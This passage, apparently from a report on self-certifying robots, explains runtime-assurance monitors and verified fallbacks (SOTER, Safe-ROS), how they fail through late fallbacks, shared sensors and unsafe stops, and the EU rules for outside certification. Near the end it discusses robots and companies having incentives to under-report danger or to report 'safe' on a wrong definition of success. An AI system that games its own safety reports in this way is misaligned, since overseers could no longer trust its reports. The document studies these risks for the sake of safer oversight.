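The next failure was in reporting. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed regulators later that day, but nobody explained it at the first meetings. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise intended to mislead the regulators. It concluded that Cruise's staff had meant to rely on a full video to show the dragging, and that poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly. Koopman points out that the company's first two written reports to the federal road safety agency also left out the dragging. On 24 October, California suspended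 Cruise's permits for driverless cars.

### A main controller with a verified fallback

Several of the engineers behind self-certification have argued that a robot's check should be separate from the software it checks. In the mooring-chain study, Zhao and colleagues require a self-certifying robot to verify itself independently of its planning and control software. They cite "defence in depth", the practice of layering protections so that no single failure disables them all.

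Runtime assurance is a common way to build such a layer. Engineers leave the main controller unverified, which lets them use a neural network or software from another company. They add a slower or more cautious fallback controller, verified in advance, and a monitor that switches between the two. *SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) presents a programming language and compiler for robots of this kind and proves when the arrangement keeps a robot safe. Its example is a drone that patrols a city.

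The engineers first define a set of safe states and, within it, a smaller "safer" set. The monitor then runs at regular intervals of length Δ:

1. It reads the robot's current state s, such as its position and speed.
2. If the main controller is in charge, the monitor works out every state the robot could reach within 2Δ, whatever commands it received. If any of these states is unsafe, the fallback takes over.
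3. If the fallback is in charge, the monitor returns control to the main controller once the robot is in the safer set.

In symbols, the fallback takes over when:

Reach(s, ∗, 2Δ) ⊄ safe

The star stands for any controller at all, so the calculation covers the worst the main controller could do.

Suppose a wheeled robot with a top speed of 1 metre a second drives towards a wall, and its fallback brakes at 1 metre per second squared. From top speed, the fallback needs half a metre to stop. If the monitor runs ten times a second, it has to predict the robot's motion 0.2 seconds ahead, in which time the robot can travel 20 centimetres. The monitor will therefore leave the main controller in charge only when the robot is at least 70 centimetres from the wall.

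The monitor looks two intervals ahead because the robot may keep moving for one interval before the next check and for another before the fallback acts. If the robot is exactly 70 centimetres from the wall at one check, it will be 60 centimetres away at the next, when the monitor triggers the switch. The fallback may take another tenth of a second to act, and by then the robot is 50 centimetres away, which is just enough. A slower monitor has to intervene earlier. If it ran only twice a second, the limit would be 1.5 metres, and the robot would spend more time under the cautious fallback.

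### What the guarantee requires

Desai and colleagues prove that the robot never leaves the safe set if it starts there, with the fallback in charge, and these conditions hold:

- The monitor runs every Δ, and both controllers run at least that often and issue the same kinds of command.
- From any safe state, the fallback can keep the robot in safe states indefinitely.
- From any state in the safer set, the robot will stay safe for 2Δ whatever commands it receives.

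The proof follows the pattern of the wall example. The monitor leaves the main controller in charge only when it has established that the robot will be safe for 2Δ. The next check comes after Δ, so if it finds danger, at least Δ of safe time remains, and the fallback acts within it. The second condition then keeps the robot safe for as long as the fallback is in charge. When the main controller takes over again, the third condition provides another 2Δ of safe time.

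The fallback must also eventually bring the robot into the safer set. The safety proof doesn't need this requirement, but without it the robot might never return to its main controller.

The main advantage of this design is that engineers don't have to prove anything about the main controller except that they know the full range of commands it can issue. They can therefore retrain a neural-network controller every week without losing the guarantee, whereas retraining would invalidate evidence from test missions.

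Safety then depends on the fallback, and the second condition is hard to meet. "Safe" has to mean more than "not touching anything". A drone flying at full speed an arm's length from a wall isn't touching the wall, but no controller can keep it from crashing. Desai and colleagues describe the safe region for their drone as the space not occupied by obstacles. For a fast drone, that region is too large, and engineers would have to exclude states from which the fallback cannot stop the drone in time.

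The same method works for dangers other than collisions. For the drone's battery, the fallback is a verified program that lands the drone. Let b be the charge left, d the most the drone could use within 2Δ, and L the charge needed to land from the greatest height it reaches. The fallback takes over when:

b − d < L

If landing takes 12 per cent of a full charge and the drone can use at most 1 per cent within 2Δ, the drone starts to land when its charge drops below 13 per cent. This threshold is better than one from a datasheet because it is based on the charge the drone needs to land.

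### Thirty-four crashes

On one test course, the drone took 10 seconds with only its main controller, which sometimes caused collisions, and 24 seconds with only the fallback. It took 14 seconds when the monitor switched between the two. The researchers also deliberately put bugs into the drone's route planner and gave the planner its own monitor and fallback, to keep faulty routes from leading the drone into obstacles. They tested the software in simulation and on a real drone.

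In their largest test, a simulation, the drone flew for 104 hours and covered about 1,500 kilometres. The main controller flew the drone more than 96 per cent of the time. The fallback took over and averted a possible failure 109 times, but the drone also crashed 34 times, or about once every three hours.

In every crash, the monitor had detected the danger and triggered the switch to the fallback, but the computer did not run the fallback in time. The researchers had used an ordinary operating system, which does not guarantee when each program will run. This broke the first condition of their proof. In the wall example, a fallback that started 0.2 seconds late would begin braking 30 centimetres from the wall and hit it at 0.63 metres a second.

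Desai and colleagues expected that a real-time operating system, which guarantees timing, would prevent these crashes, but they left this to future work. They still concluded that their design ensured safety. The crashes do not disprove the theorem, but they show how much its guarantee depends on its conditions. The crashes are also common-cause failures of a kind, because an operating system that runs one program late can also delay the fallback when it is needed.

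### One verified rule for an inspection robot

In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) put a verified safety function on a small four-wheeled robot that inspects nuclear storage areas. The robot's navigation programs build routes and send speed commands to the wheels using ROS, widely used software that passes messages between the programs on a robot. Nobody has formally verified the navigation programs, so Benjumea and colleagues added a separate safety agent that could override them.

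The agent enforces only one requirement, that the robot stop immediately if it detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres. The agent's only plan is to send a stop signal when the nearest lidar reading falls below that distance. A small program between the navigation software and the wheels normally passes on every speed command, but after a stop signal it replaces the commands with a speed of zero.

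The proof covers less than the requirement. The tool that checked the agent could not handle explicit time limits, so the researchers replaced "immediately" with "eventually". In the notation of the drone's once-a-second rule, they proved:

□ (too close → ◇ stopped)

The diamond in this formula has no time limit, so a robot that hit a storage drum and stopped a minute later would satisfy the formula. At half a metre per second, a robot covers 5 centimetres in a tenth of a second, so even a short delay could use up the whole distance.

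The terms in the formula also refer to the agent's beliefs, not to the world. The agent's program records "stopped" after it sends the signal, without measuring whether the wheels have stopped turning. If the brakes failed, the robot could roll into the drum while the agent falsely believed it had stopped, and the property would still be true. This is a serious gap for a self-certifying robot, because it would report what the agent believes.

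Benjumea and colleagues also wrote, by hand, a simplified model of the program that relays commands to the wheels. They proved that the model outputs zero speed after a stop signal and otherwise passes commands on unchanged, but they did not prove this for the program itself.

Another weakness of this design is that the agent sends a message only when the robot has to stop. If the agent crashed or lost its connection, no message would arrive and the robot would keep going. The proof would still hold, because it requires commands to be passed on when there is no stop signal. A similar lack of signals kept the backup systems off on the airliner where two engines ran out of fuel. It would be better for the agent to send an "all clear" several times a second and for the robot to stop when one does not arrive. The robot would then stop unnecessarily whenever it lost a few messages, but it would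 also stop if the agent failed.

The tests were encouraging. In a simulated waste store, the navigation software often steered the robot too close to walls, and the agent stopped it. In the laboratory, the researchers moved cones and barrels into the robot's way, and it stopped every time. They do not report how many trials they ran, how quickly the robot stopped or how much space it left.

### What separate software still shares

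In Safe-ROS, the agent runs outside ROS and is written in a different programming language from the navigation software, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the other. However, both run on the same computer and use the same lidar. The navigation software also uses this lidar to estimate how far the robot has moved and to find its position on the map. If dust on the lidar hid an obstacle, it would mislead both the agent and the navigation software.

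The agent and the navigation software also receive the same simplified lidar data. The lidar measures distances in three dimensions, but an unverified program reduces them to a flat slice before either one uses them. If a pipe sticks out from a wall above or below the slice, neither will detect it. Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge that a finished system should have separate computers and redundant sensors, and they combined the agent and the navigation software only to demonstrate the idea.

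SOTER has the same dependence, though only as an assumption that the robot's estimate of its own state is accurate to within known bounds. It also assumes that obstacles do not move and that their positions are known in advance. Known bounds are easy to allow for. If the wheeled robot's distance sensor may be wrong by 10 centimetres, the monitor can switch at 80 centimetres instead of 70. But if the sensor overstates the distance by 30 centimetres and nobody has allowed for it, the fallback may start only 20 centimetres from the wall. The robot would then hit the wall at 0.77 metres a second, even though the monitor and the fallback had both worked as designed.

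A monitor that relied on the Cruise taxi's object tracker would also have failed. The tracker did not show a pedestrian under the taxi, so the monitor would have had no basis for stopping the taxi from pulling over.

Zhao and colleagues require a monitor to be independent only of the planner, but a separate monitor that used the robot's sensor would still miss any mud the sensor failed to detect. Their 2018 method also lets engineers take part of the risk model from the planning software. If they do, a mistake in the planner's model of the mission would carry over into the check on the planner.

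Separate sensors reduce shared errors, but they add weight, use power and, like any second detector, can raise extra false alarms. Simple sensors that share little with the main system may also react late, as the taxi's wheel-speed check did. Engineers who can add only one sensor should choose one that catches the errors the robot and its monitor are most likely to share. An underwater robot with cameras probably needs sonar, while a taxi might need a sensor that detects a person underneath it.

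### When stopping is dangerous

A fallback is only useful if it leaves the robot safe. Benjumea and colleagues note that stopping does not guarantee this, since the robot may halt next to a hazard. A robot that stops beside a strong source of radiation may damage its electronics while it waits for someone to fetch it. An underwater robot that switches off its thrusters in a current will drift, perhaps into the structure it came to inspect.

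Driverless cars face a similar choice after a fault or a collision, because a car that stops in a traffic lane may be hit from behind or block an ambulance. The industry calls the result they should aim for a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the term overstates the requirement, which is only a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash, not the lowest possible risk. He suggests that the Cruise taxi may have pulled over so readily because earlier breakdowns had blocked streets and brought the company heavy criticism.

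In that crash, the manoeuvre that was supposed to make the taxi safe caused the dragging. The same manoeuvre would have been reasonable after a minor knock to the side with a clear road ahead. In SOTER's terms, the fallback failed the second condition, because there was a state from which it could not keep people safe. Engineers therefore have to verify that a fallback is safe from every state in which the robot might use it, including those after an accident, when sensors may be damaged and people may be in unusual places.

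Two-legged robots make this harder still. A wheeled robot usually stays upright when its power is cut, but a two-legged robot in mid-step falls over, possibly onto someone beside it. A safer fallback is for the robot to step into a stable stance and then lower itself to the ground, but this requires a working computer and motors and an accurate sense of balance. The fallback therefore depends on many of the parts whose failure might have triggered it.

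## Outside certification and what the law requires

A monitor with its own computer and sensors can still come from the company that built the robot. If that company's engineers believe pulling over is the right response to a collision, they will probably build a monitor that allows it. An independent assessor has no stake in keeping the robot at work, can examine the reasoning behind its design, and can refuse to approve it.

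### What an outside assessor adds

In European product law, the assessor is a "notified body", an organisation that a national authority has found competent and independent enough to assess other companies' products. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, sets the conditions for bodies that assess machinery. These bodies may not make, sell, own or maintain the machines they assess, or work as consultants on them. The pay of their senior managers and assessors may not depend on the number of assessments carried out or on the results.

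This independence matters most where engineers have to use judgement, such as in choosing a monitor's thresholds. A robot that halts less often is worth more to its maker, and the mooring-chain robot's 5 per cent limit on the risk of catastrophic damage would let it attempt more cleaning than a limit of 0.1 per cent. A second monitor from the same company would probably use the same limit, but an outside assessor can ask why it is not lower.

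An assessor can also examine evidence that a monitor never receives. Fisher and colleagues point out that certification sometimes has to consider why a system acted as it did, not just what it did. Their example is a car that breaks the speed limit. It may have stored the wrong limit, or calculated that speeding was the only way to avoid an accident. A speed monitor would register the same violation in both cases, but someone with access to the software and design documents could tell them apart.

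The Cruise crash, in which investigators found no malfunction, shows why this access is useful. Unlike a monitor, a reviewer who studied the design beforehand could have asked what the taxi would do if it lost track of a person just before hitting her, although the reviewer might not have thought of that question.

Manufacturers have reason to take a notified body's questions seriously, because the body must withhold its certificate if a machine does not meet the requirements. It must also tell the national authority about the refusal and share relevant information about negative results with other bodies that assess similar machines, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to find a more lenient body. After approval, a regulator may be able to stop a whole fleet, as California did with Cruise's, whereas a monitor usually stops one robot.

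### The limits of outside assessment

California's officials also depended on Cruise for information, and at their first meetings nobody from the company explained that the taxi had dragged the pedestrian. Notified bodies have a similar weakness. The manufacturer carries out the risk assessment and writes the technical documentation, so an assessor who works mainly from these documents may never learn about a hazard the manufacturer overlooked or left out.

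To show that a self-check misses fewer than 5 per cent of dangers, an independent assessor needs 59 detected events, just as the manufacturer does. The assessor can stage these events, which is expensive, or accept the manufacturer's tests, which means relying on the manufacturer's own evidence again. A sensible compromise is to repeat a small random sample of the manufacturer's tests and add some faults that the manufacturer does not know about in advance.

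Cost is a particular problem in the machinery sector, because about 98 per cent of its companies are small or medium-sized. The Machinery Regulation requires notified bodies to take such companies' needs into account when they set their fees. These fees also limit the bodies' independence. An assessor's salary must not depend on approving a robot, but the organisation still earns its income from the companies it assesses.

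The rules also change slowly. The European Union adopted the Machinery Regulation in June 2023, but most of it applies only from 20 January 2027. According to *ARC*, a learning robot may become a substantively different system in 90 days, and the regulation's delay is more than 14 times that long.

### Who assesses what in the European Union

For most machines, the manufacturer checks its own product against the requirements, signs a declaration that the product meets them and attaches the CE marking. This is manufacturer self-certification in the legal sense, and it will remain the normal procedure when the Machinery Regulation replaces the 2006 directive.

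The regulation makes two exceptions. For one group of products, including certain saws, presses and devices that detect people, the manufacturer may do the assessment only if it follows official European standards or specifications that cover all the relevant requirements. For a smaller group, the manufacturer must always involve a notified body. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, lists six categories in this group. Most are mechanical, such as lifts for servicing vehicles, but two cover systems that perform safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". One covers safety components sold separately, and the other covers systems built into a machine.

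A manufacturer in this group can choose between three procedures:

- The notified body examines a type of product, and the manufacturer then ensures that every unit matches it.
- The body approves the manufacturer's quality system and monitors it afterwards.
- The body verifies an individual machine.

The last procedure would suit a single robot built for one reactor. The quality-system procedure looks best for a robot that receives regular updates, because the body stays involved after the sale. But the body then relies on the manufacturer's process for producing safe updates and may not test each one.

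When a learned safety system is built into a machine, the notified body has to assess only that system. A company could therefore control a robot with a large neural network, add a conventional emergency stop, and do its own assessment of the whole machine, as long as the network performs no safety function. This rule encourages manufacturers to use simple monitors and verified fallbacks, which is good for safety, but it also means no outsider has to examine the learned policy that makes the fallback necessary.

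### Should manufacturers certify their own machines?

The preamble to the Machinery Regulation justifies manufacturer assessment by stating that the manufacturer is "best placed" to assess the product because it knows the design and production process in detail. An outside assessor might need months to learn what the engineers already know. The declaration also makes the manufacturer legally responsible for compliance, so the manufacturer cannot blame an assessor who approved the machine.

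Authorities can still act after a machine is on sale. Manufacturers must keep the technical documentation for at least ten years, and national authorities can demand the source code it contains if they need it to check compliance. They can order corrections or a recall, and they can act against a machine that meets every requirement if it still presents a risk.

Correction after release works only if the problem is discovered before it does serious harm. Two American robotaxi cases turned out differently. Waymo recalled its cars after incidents in closed freeway lanes that, according to the company, had hurt nobody. These incidents took place on public roads, where other people could see them. In Cruise's case, the first correction came after a serious injury.

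This arrangement suits robots in extreme environments less well than it suits cars. If an underwater robot scrapes a pipeline and its software records a normal inspection, no witness can contradict the report, and the manufacturer may not know either. The manufacturer's self-certification then depends on the robot's, and one sensor fault can make both wrong. There is a good case for outside assessment of these robots before use, or at least of the software that determines what they record.

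### Would a learned self-check need a notified body?

The Machinery Regulation defines a safety function as one that helps carry out a protective measure to remove or reduce a risk, and whose failure could increase that risk. A self-check that halts a robot before it reaches a worker clearly meets this definition, but a program that reports battery wear so that engineers can plan maintenance probably does not.

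It is less clear whether a self-check that only displays "safe" on an operator's screen counts as a safety function, and its manufacturer might call it information rather than protection. But Conlon and colleagues found that people handed over control to robots that reported high confidence, so a false report can remove the safeguard of the operator's attention. If the safety case relies on operators to act on the report, the self-check ought to count as a safety function.

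The risk must also be to people, because the regulation defines risk in terms of injury and damage to health. A separately sold component counts as a safety component only if its failure endangers people. A self-check that protects an unmanned pipeline would qualify if a leak could hurt a crew on the platform above, but perhaps not if the only likely loss was the robot. This is awkward for the 2018 proposal, because operators send these robots to places where there are no people.

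The regulation also does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear what the term covers. It could mean only systems that continue to learn in use, which would fit the requirement that manufacturers consider hazards from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour during its life. A broader reading would include a neural network that engineers trained once and then froze. Intertek (2025) takes this broader view, arguing that the evolution occurs during training and shows in the network's behaviour afterwards. Intertek sells assessments, so it would benefit if more products needed them.

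The narrow reading fits the wording better, although the reasons for requiring outside assessment support the broad one. The European Commission can put a high-risk category in the strictest group if official standards are lacking or existing methods of risk assessment are uncertain. Both reasons apply to a frozen network, since its errors may be as hard for the manufacturer to predict as those of a network that continues to learn.

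The narrow reading would also produce some odd results:

| Software on the robot | Would a notified body have to assess it? |
|---|---|
| A fixed radiation threshold that halts the robot | Not as a learned system |
| A neural failure detector that halts the robot, frozen after training | Only on the broad reading |
| A risk estimate that the robot updates during its mission and uses to decide whether to stop | Probably, if such updating counts as machine learning |
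| A learned policy with a separate conventional emergency stop | No, unless the policy also performs a safety function |
| A battery report used only to plan maintenance | Probably not |

The updated risk estimate could be the one Zhao and colleagues designed for the mooring-chain robot. An assessor can check its formulas by hand, yet a notified body would have to assess it because it changes in use. The frozen detector might contain millions of numbers that nobody can interpret, but its manufacturer could avoid the automatic requirement for outside assessment. A rule based on whether anyone can explain and test a system's errors would make more sense than one based on when the system stopped learning.

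Some robots in this field may fall outside the regulation. It excludes road vehicles, seagoing vessels, mobile offshore units and the machinery installed on board them. It also excludes machinery for nuclear installations if complying might undermine nuclear safety. The patrol robot in the nuclear store would normally be covered, but an underwater robot that forms part of a ship's equipment might not be.

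### The robot's records as evidence

Under the Machinery Regulation, a robot's own data can serve as evidence. Machines with self-evolving behaviour must be able to record data about the decisions of their safety software, and this data must remain available for one year. A separate log of interventions and new versions of safety software must cover five years. Both records serve only to show that the machine complies with the requirements when a national authority makes a reasoned request.

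This rightly makes the data evidence for an authority to judge, without giving legal force to the robot's own conclusion. An inspector can use an entry such as "obstacle at 0.6 metres, fallback started after 0.1 seconds" to check whether the robot responded in time, but can learn very little from one that reads only "safe".

Even detailed records can repeat the robot's errors, such as omitting mud that its sensor missed. An inspector needs something to compare them with, such as another robot's sonar data or a video from the site. One year of records may be too little to estimate how often a self-check misses rare dangers, so a certifier should require manufacturers to keep relevant data for longer.

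Several of the regulation's design rules are directly relevant to self-certifying robots. A machine with self-evolving behaviour must not act beyond its defined task and movement space, so somebody has to define both. It must not change its own settings or rules, even while learning, if the change could create a hazard. This would rule out a monitor that gradually raises the motor temperature it treats as normal, if the overheating could hurt someone.

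Protective devices must also "remain fully effective or give a stop command". The Safe-ROS inspection robot would probably fail this requirement as built, because it keeps moving if its safety agent crashes. An outside assessor could find this flaw by reading the design, even though the robot stopped every time in the laboratory tests.

### When an approved robot changes

A later change can require a new assessment if it is a "substantial modification", but the definition is narrow. The Machinery Regulation counts a change, whether to hardware or software, only if it meets all these conditions:

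- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
- It makes certain further protection necessary, either guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

If the owner of a patrol robot fitted a heavier arm that the manufacturer never planned for, and the robot then needed a counterweight to stop it tipping over, this would be a substantial modification and the owner would have to carry out a new assessment. Retraining the robot's self-check every month would not count as a substantial modification if the manufacturer had planned it from the start, even if a new version missed twice as many dangers.

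In this case, the manufacturer must also cover foreseen updates in the risk assessment before the sale, and correct a product that it has reason to believe no longer complies. But the assessment before the sale covers the plan to retrain, not the result. If retrained robots vary as much as the language models that Feng and colleagues trained repeatedly, approving the training procedure provides little assurance about any particular update. A notified body should therefore make its approval conditional on a fixed set of tests for each new version, including some that the manufacturer has not seen.

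### The AI Act and the July 2026 amendment

The European Union also has a general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, which would have applied to machinery alongside the Machinery Regulation. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery to a list of products to which only a few of the AI Act's provisions apply directly. Eurogip, a French workplace safety organisation, explains that a manufacturer will in principle not need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

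The European Commission must instead add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. These requirements must provide protection consistent with the AI Act and reflect its rules on matters such as quality management and monitoring after sale. They must apply by 2 August 2028, up to 18 months after the Machinery Regulation takes effect. Until then, notified bodies will assess learned safety systems against the regulation's existing requirements, which contain much less detail about AI.

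The Omnibus also clarifies that a system has a safety function under the AI Act only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. Systems intended solely for automation, performance optimisation or similar purposes do not count. Including property helps cover robots on the seabed, but the provider determines the system's intended purpose. A company might therefore describe a self-check as a way to reduce downtime, even though its customers rely on it to prevent accidents. Authorities should compare the stated purpose with the operator instructions for responding when the self-check reports danger.

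### Industry standards

Following the right standard can make it much easier to show compliance with the law, although standards are not themselves laws. The European Union presumes that machinery built to one of its officially recognised standards meets the requirements that the standard covers. ISO 10218 and ISO/TS 15066 cover industrial robots, and Fisher and colleagues also list ISO 13482, which covers personal care robots.

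For a robot to certify its own compliance, its software would need a precise version of the standard. In 2020 Fisher and colleagues wrote that nobody could yet turn written standards into formal specifications that a tool could use to check and certify a system's behaviour. Engineers can translate individual rules, such as a maximum speed near people. But a requirement to carry out an adequate risk assessment applies to the engineers' work before the robot moves, so the robot's sensors cannot show whether they did it well.

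Robots that have to balance actively do not yet have their own industrial safety standard, but an international committee is writing one, ISO 25785-1. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American automation trade association A3, described the project in a talk that ZDNet Korea reported on in February 2026. Work began in May 2025, and more than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part. They aim to publish the standard in about May 2028, which Franklin called fast for a standard.

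The committee could not easily agree on what a humanoid robot is, since designs differ in their number of arms and legs and some have wheels. It therefore defined the robots by their main hazard, that they may fall over when they lose power. The standard will cover two-legged robots, four-legged robots and other machines that have to balance. This is sensible because the danger to someone standing beside the robot depends on how it falls rather than whether it looks human.

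Until 2028, manufacturers and assessors will have to decide for themselves what a safe stop means for such a robot. Even a finished standard may not settle the matter quickly. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that researchers were slow to take up key safety standards as the technology advanced.

### Approving one use and place at a time

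In the dynamic certification proposed by Bakirtzis and colleagues, designers and regulators revise the list of permitted uses and contexts as evidence accumulates, through three stages of testing:

1. In early-phase testing, the designers check in a laboratory or on a computer model that the parts work together as intended.
2. In transitional testing, they put the robot in difficult but controlled situations, to find out where it fails.
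3. In confirmatory testing, the robot does real work under close supervision, which they gradually reduce as they learn how it behaves.

The robot can move back a stage as well as forward. If a delivery drone loses its connection more often than expected during real work, it can return to an industrial park for more tests. The designers can also change the drone, which is harder once a conventional certifier has assessed a finished product.

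A simple calculation for Bakirtzis and colleagues' delivery drone shows where the robot's own reports would help. Let p be the chance that the drone loses its connection during a flight and has to land on the spot, and q the chance that a delivery robot is underneath when it lands. If these are independent, the risk per flight is:

risk = p × q

Suppose the regulator accepts a risk of 1 in 100,000 and q is 1 in 200. Then p must be no more than 1 in 500. If the drone makes about 1,500 suburban flights without losing its connection, the regulator can be 95 per cent confident that p is below this limit in the suburbs, and can approve flights there. If the drone loses its connection on 10 of 500 test flights in the city, the estimated risk there is 1 in 10,000, ten times the accepted level. The regulator could refuse city flights or restrict landings to roofs.

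The drone's reports give an estimate of p for each place, and the ground station can confirm the reports from its own record of the connection. But the drone cannot estimate q unless it can detect the delivery robots below, so q has to come from another source. The acceptable risk of 1 in 100,000 is for people to decide, and is one of the judgements that Rushby would not move to run time.

A robot's reports could also help regulators measure how well its self-check works in each context. In transitional testing, testers create the danger, so they know whether a report of "safe" is a miss. Once the robot is at work, it reports "safe" both when a mission is safe and when it misses a danger, and regulators can't tell the two apart unless something goes wrong. A regulator who widened the approval after 10,000 reports of "safe" might be relying on a self-check that never raises an alarm.

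Another kind of failure would not appear in the reports. Bakirtzis and colleagues warn that a system may work exactly as designed but use a different definition of success from its users'. A delivery drone might count a parcel as delivered when it lands in the right garden, even if it lands in the pond. The drone's report of success would be correct by its own definition, so only the customer's complaint would reveal the problem.

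For these reasons, approval should be easier to narrow than to widen. If the drone reports that it is losing its connection, it can stop flying in that district at once, and a person can review the case later. A false alarm would prevent some deliveries. The assessor should have to approve any widening, based partly on evidence that neither the robot nor its manufacturer controls. European law already provides a basis for narrowing. A notified body that monitors a manufacturer's quality system must restrict, suspend or withdraw its approval if the manufacturer does not correct a failure to comply.

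However, a company that loses territory whenever its robots report danger has a reason to make them report less. Bakirtzis and colleagues note that a collision between a drone and a delivery robot in early testing could delay certification even if neither was damaged. The company faces the same incentive as a robot that gets more reward for reporting "safe". Regulators could reduce this incentive by treating a promptly reported incident as grounds for a temporary restriction and an unreported one as grounds for withdrawing approval. They would still have to find unreported incidents, through surprise inspections and records from customers, ground stations and other robots.
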